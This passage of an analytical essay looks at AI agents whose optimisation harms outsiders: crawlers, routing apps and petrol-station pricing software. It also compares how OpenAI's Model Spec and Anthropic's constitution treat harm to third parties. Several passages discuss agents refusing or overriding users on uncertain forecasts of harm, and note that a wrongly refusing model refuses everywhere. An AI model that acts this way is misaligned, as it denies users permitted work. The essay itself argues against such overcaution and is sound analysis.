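The difference reward misses harm that many agents cause together when removing any one of them wouldn't change the outcome. Suppose 100 crawlers visit a small website that fails when more than 50 arrive at once. If one stays away, 99 remain and the site still fails. Every crawler's difference reward is zero, so none of them learns to hold back. If the same company built all 100, the evaluator should compare the outcome with what would happen if all of them were removed, because the company made one decision that produced 100 copies.

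The German petrol stations show the opposite problem. Margins rose only when both stations in an area had the software, so removing it from either one would remove the whole increase, and each station gets the blame for all of it.

Calculating *G* without the agent also requires a model of how everyone else would react. On a road, it may be reasonable to assume that other drivers would keep the same routes for one morning. But a pricing agent's rival would respond within a few rounds, and the estimate could be badly wrong if the model ignored that.

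The last difficulty is commercial. In the best traffic pattern, drivers on the link take 45 minutes and everyone else takes 67.5. An app that asked some users to accept the longer trip would lose them to a competitor that didn't. The reward is therefore easier to use where one organisation controls all the agents, as with a fleet of delivery vans.

An outside body may be able to steer agents without changing their rewards. Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan (2025), in *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations*, simulate Braess's network with drivers that use Q-learning. A recommender chooses the signal each driver sees before picking a route. A Q-learner keeps separate estimates for each signal, so the recommender can show it one that currently leads it to the route that is best for the system as a whole. This steered the drivers towards the best overall traffic pattern,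 even when there were many of them. Carissimo and colleagues suspect that it would not work on no-regret learners. Human drivers might also object to signals chosen to influence them rather than to inform them about the roads.

### What developers tell their models about wider harm

An AI agent that foresees harm to outsiders can do as its user asked, warn the user, choose an alternative that serves the user almost as well, or decline. The developer's specification should help it choose.

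OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed preventing serious harm "to users or others" among its aims. A year later, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, which *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. Both values can apply to people who never used the model.

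OpenAI also limits how far its models should go on society's behalf. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously. If OpenAI trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on what it thinks is good for society, it would be judging moral questions for everyone.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the principle that a model should control and communicate side effects has moved from root level, which users can't override, to user level, where a user can explicitly set it aside. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though it made no practical difference according to the AI model he consulted. The firmest limits are unchanged. A new root-level rule requires models to treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a simulation, unless instructions explicitly say otherwise.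 If models follow it, developers will get more trustworthy results from group tests.

Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of rules for action, in contrast to Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to care about the people its actions affect as well as the people it talks to. Claude should consider how likely, severe and reversible a harm is, how many people it would affect, and how directly Claude would cause it. Anthropic wants Claude to take special responsibility for harm it causes itself, but puts many limits on Claude stepping in to prevent other harm it hasn't been asked to address.

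Anthropic comes close to discussing divergence in one passage of its constitution, where it notes that every copy of a model has the same weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), so the copies tend to make the same choices and their mistakes compound. The passage describes the risk well, but a single copy can do little to reduce that risk. Both companies let the model judge whether a minute's delay for thousands of strangers is enough to matter.

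#### Comply, warn, choose an alternative or decline

When a near-equal alternative exists, recommending it is usually the best response. If the main road takes 18.5 minutes and a side street past a school takes 18, an assistant can recommend the main road and explain why. The user loses half a minute and can still choose the side street. Google's ten-city experiment applied the same idea on a larger scale. To be honest and transparent, an assistant should also tell its user about the trade-off.

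Warnings work well when the user doesn't know about the harm and would care, but they work badly for many externalities because the user benefits. For example, a shopkeeper may be pleased to hear that customers will pay more.

Declining makes sense when the harm is serious and likely, or when the action is plainly illegal, such as agreeing on prices with a competitor. For small or remote effects, the agent should normally do as its user asked. For example, a delivery van adds a little congestion to every road it uses, but an assistant should still plan its route.

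#### The risk of acting on a doubtful forecast

The less certain a forecast of harm is, the less the response should burden the user. Suppose an action would cause outsiders a loss of 100 if the harm occurred. If declining causes the user a loss of 10, declining is worthwhile only when the chance of harm is above 10%. An alternative that causes the user a loss of 1 is worthwhile above 1%, provided that it prevents the harm.

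An agent will often have little idea what that chance is. In Großmann's example, an AI system helps a drug company improve a protein interaction that seems harmless. The danger depends on whether a pathogen that relies on a similar interaction emerges later. Forecasts about crowds are also hard, because the same action can help at one adoption rate and do harm at another. On Braess's network, the first 500 app users reduced total travel time and later ones increased it. A copy of an assistant that talks to one driver may not know which group that driver is in.

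Overriding users to protect the wider system can also make that system worse. A model that wrongly refuses a job may refuse it everywhere, while a human planner with the same mistaken belief lets down one client. If every copy of a navigation assistant expects a jam on the main road and sends its user down a side street to spare other drivers, the jam will form on the side street.

In the passages of the new Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI tells its models to point out overlooked consequences and help users reflect. A model should not treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. This approach is sensible when the consequences fall mainly on the user. It protects other people less, because a user who has thought carefully may still prefer to gain at their expense.

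The agent should deal with harm it can see in its own task and leave harm that comes from millions of similar tasks to the developer, who can see the adoption rate, run an experiment and change every copy at once. The developer can also set a limit in advance, such as a ban on messages to competitors about prices, which is much safer than asking each agent to forecast the state of the market.

### A verdict in six lines

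A single word such as "success" or "misaligned" hides most of what the evaluator has found out. It is better to report six findings separately:

1. **Target met:** did users get what the optimiser promised them?
2. **System worse:** did the outcomes chosen in advance get worse, and for whom?
3. **Cause shown:** how strong is the evidence that the outcome would have been better without the optimiser?
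4. **Harm foreseeable:** could the developer or user have expected it with the knowledge available at the time?
5. **Better option available:** is there a practical alternative that keeps most of the benefit and does less harm?
6. **Who could change it:** which person or organisation has the power to act, and do they have a reason to?

The first three lines are the conditions for a divergence. Foreseeability affects blame, and the last two lines affect what to do next. Combining the lines into a score would be a mistake, because a clear "yes" on the first can't make up for a "yes" on the second.

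The table gives the verdicts on DeepMind's cooling controller, Google Maps at high adoption in the simulation of Rome, and the pricing software in German areas with two petrol stations.

| | Cooling controller | Routing app | Pricing software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target met | Yes | Probably, but the study assumed it | Yes, margins rose by 28% when both stations adopted |
| System worse | Yes, Google's total electricity use rose | Yes, emissions were 2.22% higher than without the app | Yes for drivers, though most of their loss went to the stations |
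| Cause shown | No | Only in the simulation | Fairly well |
| Harm foreseeable | No harm shown | Yes | Partly in 2017, clearly now |
| Better option available | None needed | Probably | Possibly |
| Who could change it | Google and governments, for the growth in energy use | Google and the city | The stations, the software company and legislators |

The cooling controller succeeded on every view of alignment, because it didn't cause the growth in Google's energy use.

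The verdict on the routing app is less settled, because a simulation that depends on its assumptions about other drivers can't prove a divergence. The harm was foreseeable, since economists have understood selfish routing for a century. It would be reasonable to ask Google to test in Rome the change it tried in its ten-city experiment, even if the app has done no harm there, because the fifth line doesn't depend on the second.

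The pricing software is the strongest case of the three. It met its fixed target, so Großmann and Christiano would have no reason to call it misaligned. It probably fails on the fair-treatment view, because the stations gained at their customers' expense and competition policy exists largely to prevent that. The pair of stations fails on the group view.

If the second line adds up everyone's gains and losses, it will show only a small net loss, because the stations gain most of what the drivers lose. A separate figure for drivers is more useful to a regulator whose job is to protect drivers.

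Economists knew long before 2017 that sellers who watch each other can keep prices high without an agreement, but the best-known demonstration that simple algorithms can learn to do so came in 2020. A station owner who installed the software in 2017 could fairly claim not to have foreseen that it would keep prices high, but the company that sells it today can't. The evidence that a better option exists is weaker. Prices in laboratory markets fell when one agent had less market data than the other, or when agents changed their pricing policy less often, but nobody has shown that either change would work at petrol stations.

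The last line is about power as well as blame. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that a developer's duties to users fall on whoever actually controls the relevant part of the system, and that parties who share control share the duties. The argument depends partly on users' reliance on the developer, which outsiders such as petrol buyers don't have. Even so, control is a sensible place to start when looking for someone to fix the problem. Either petrol station could have ended the increase by dropping the software, but it would have lost its own extra profit, so the pressure to change would probably have to come from a regulator.
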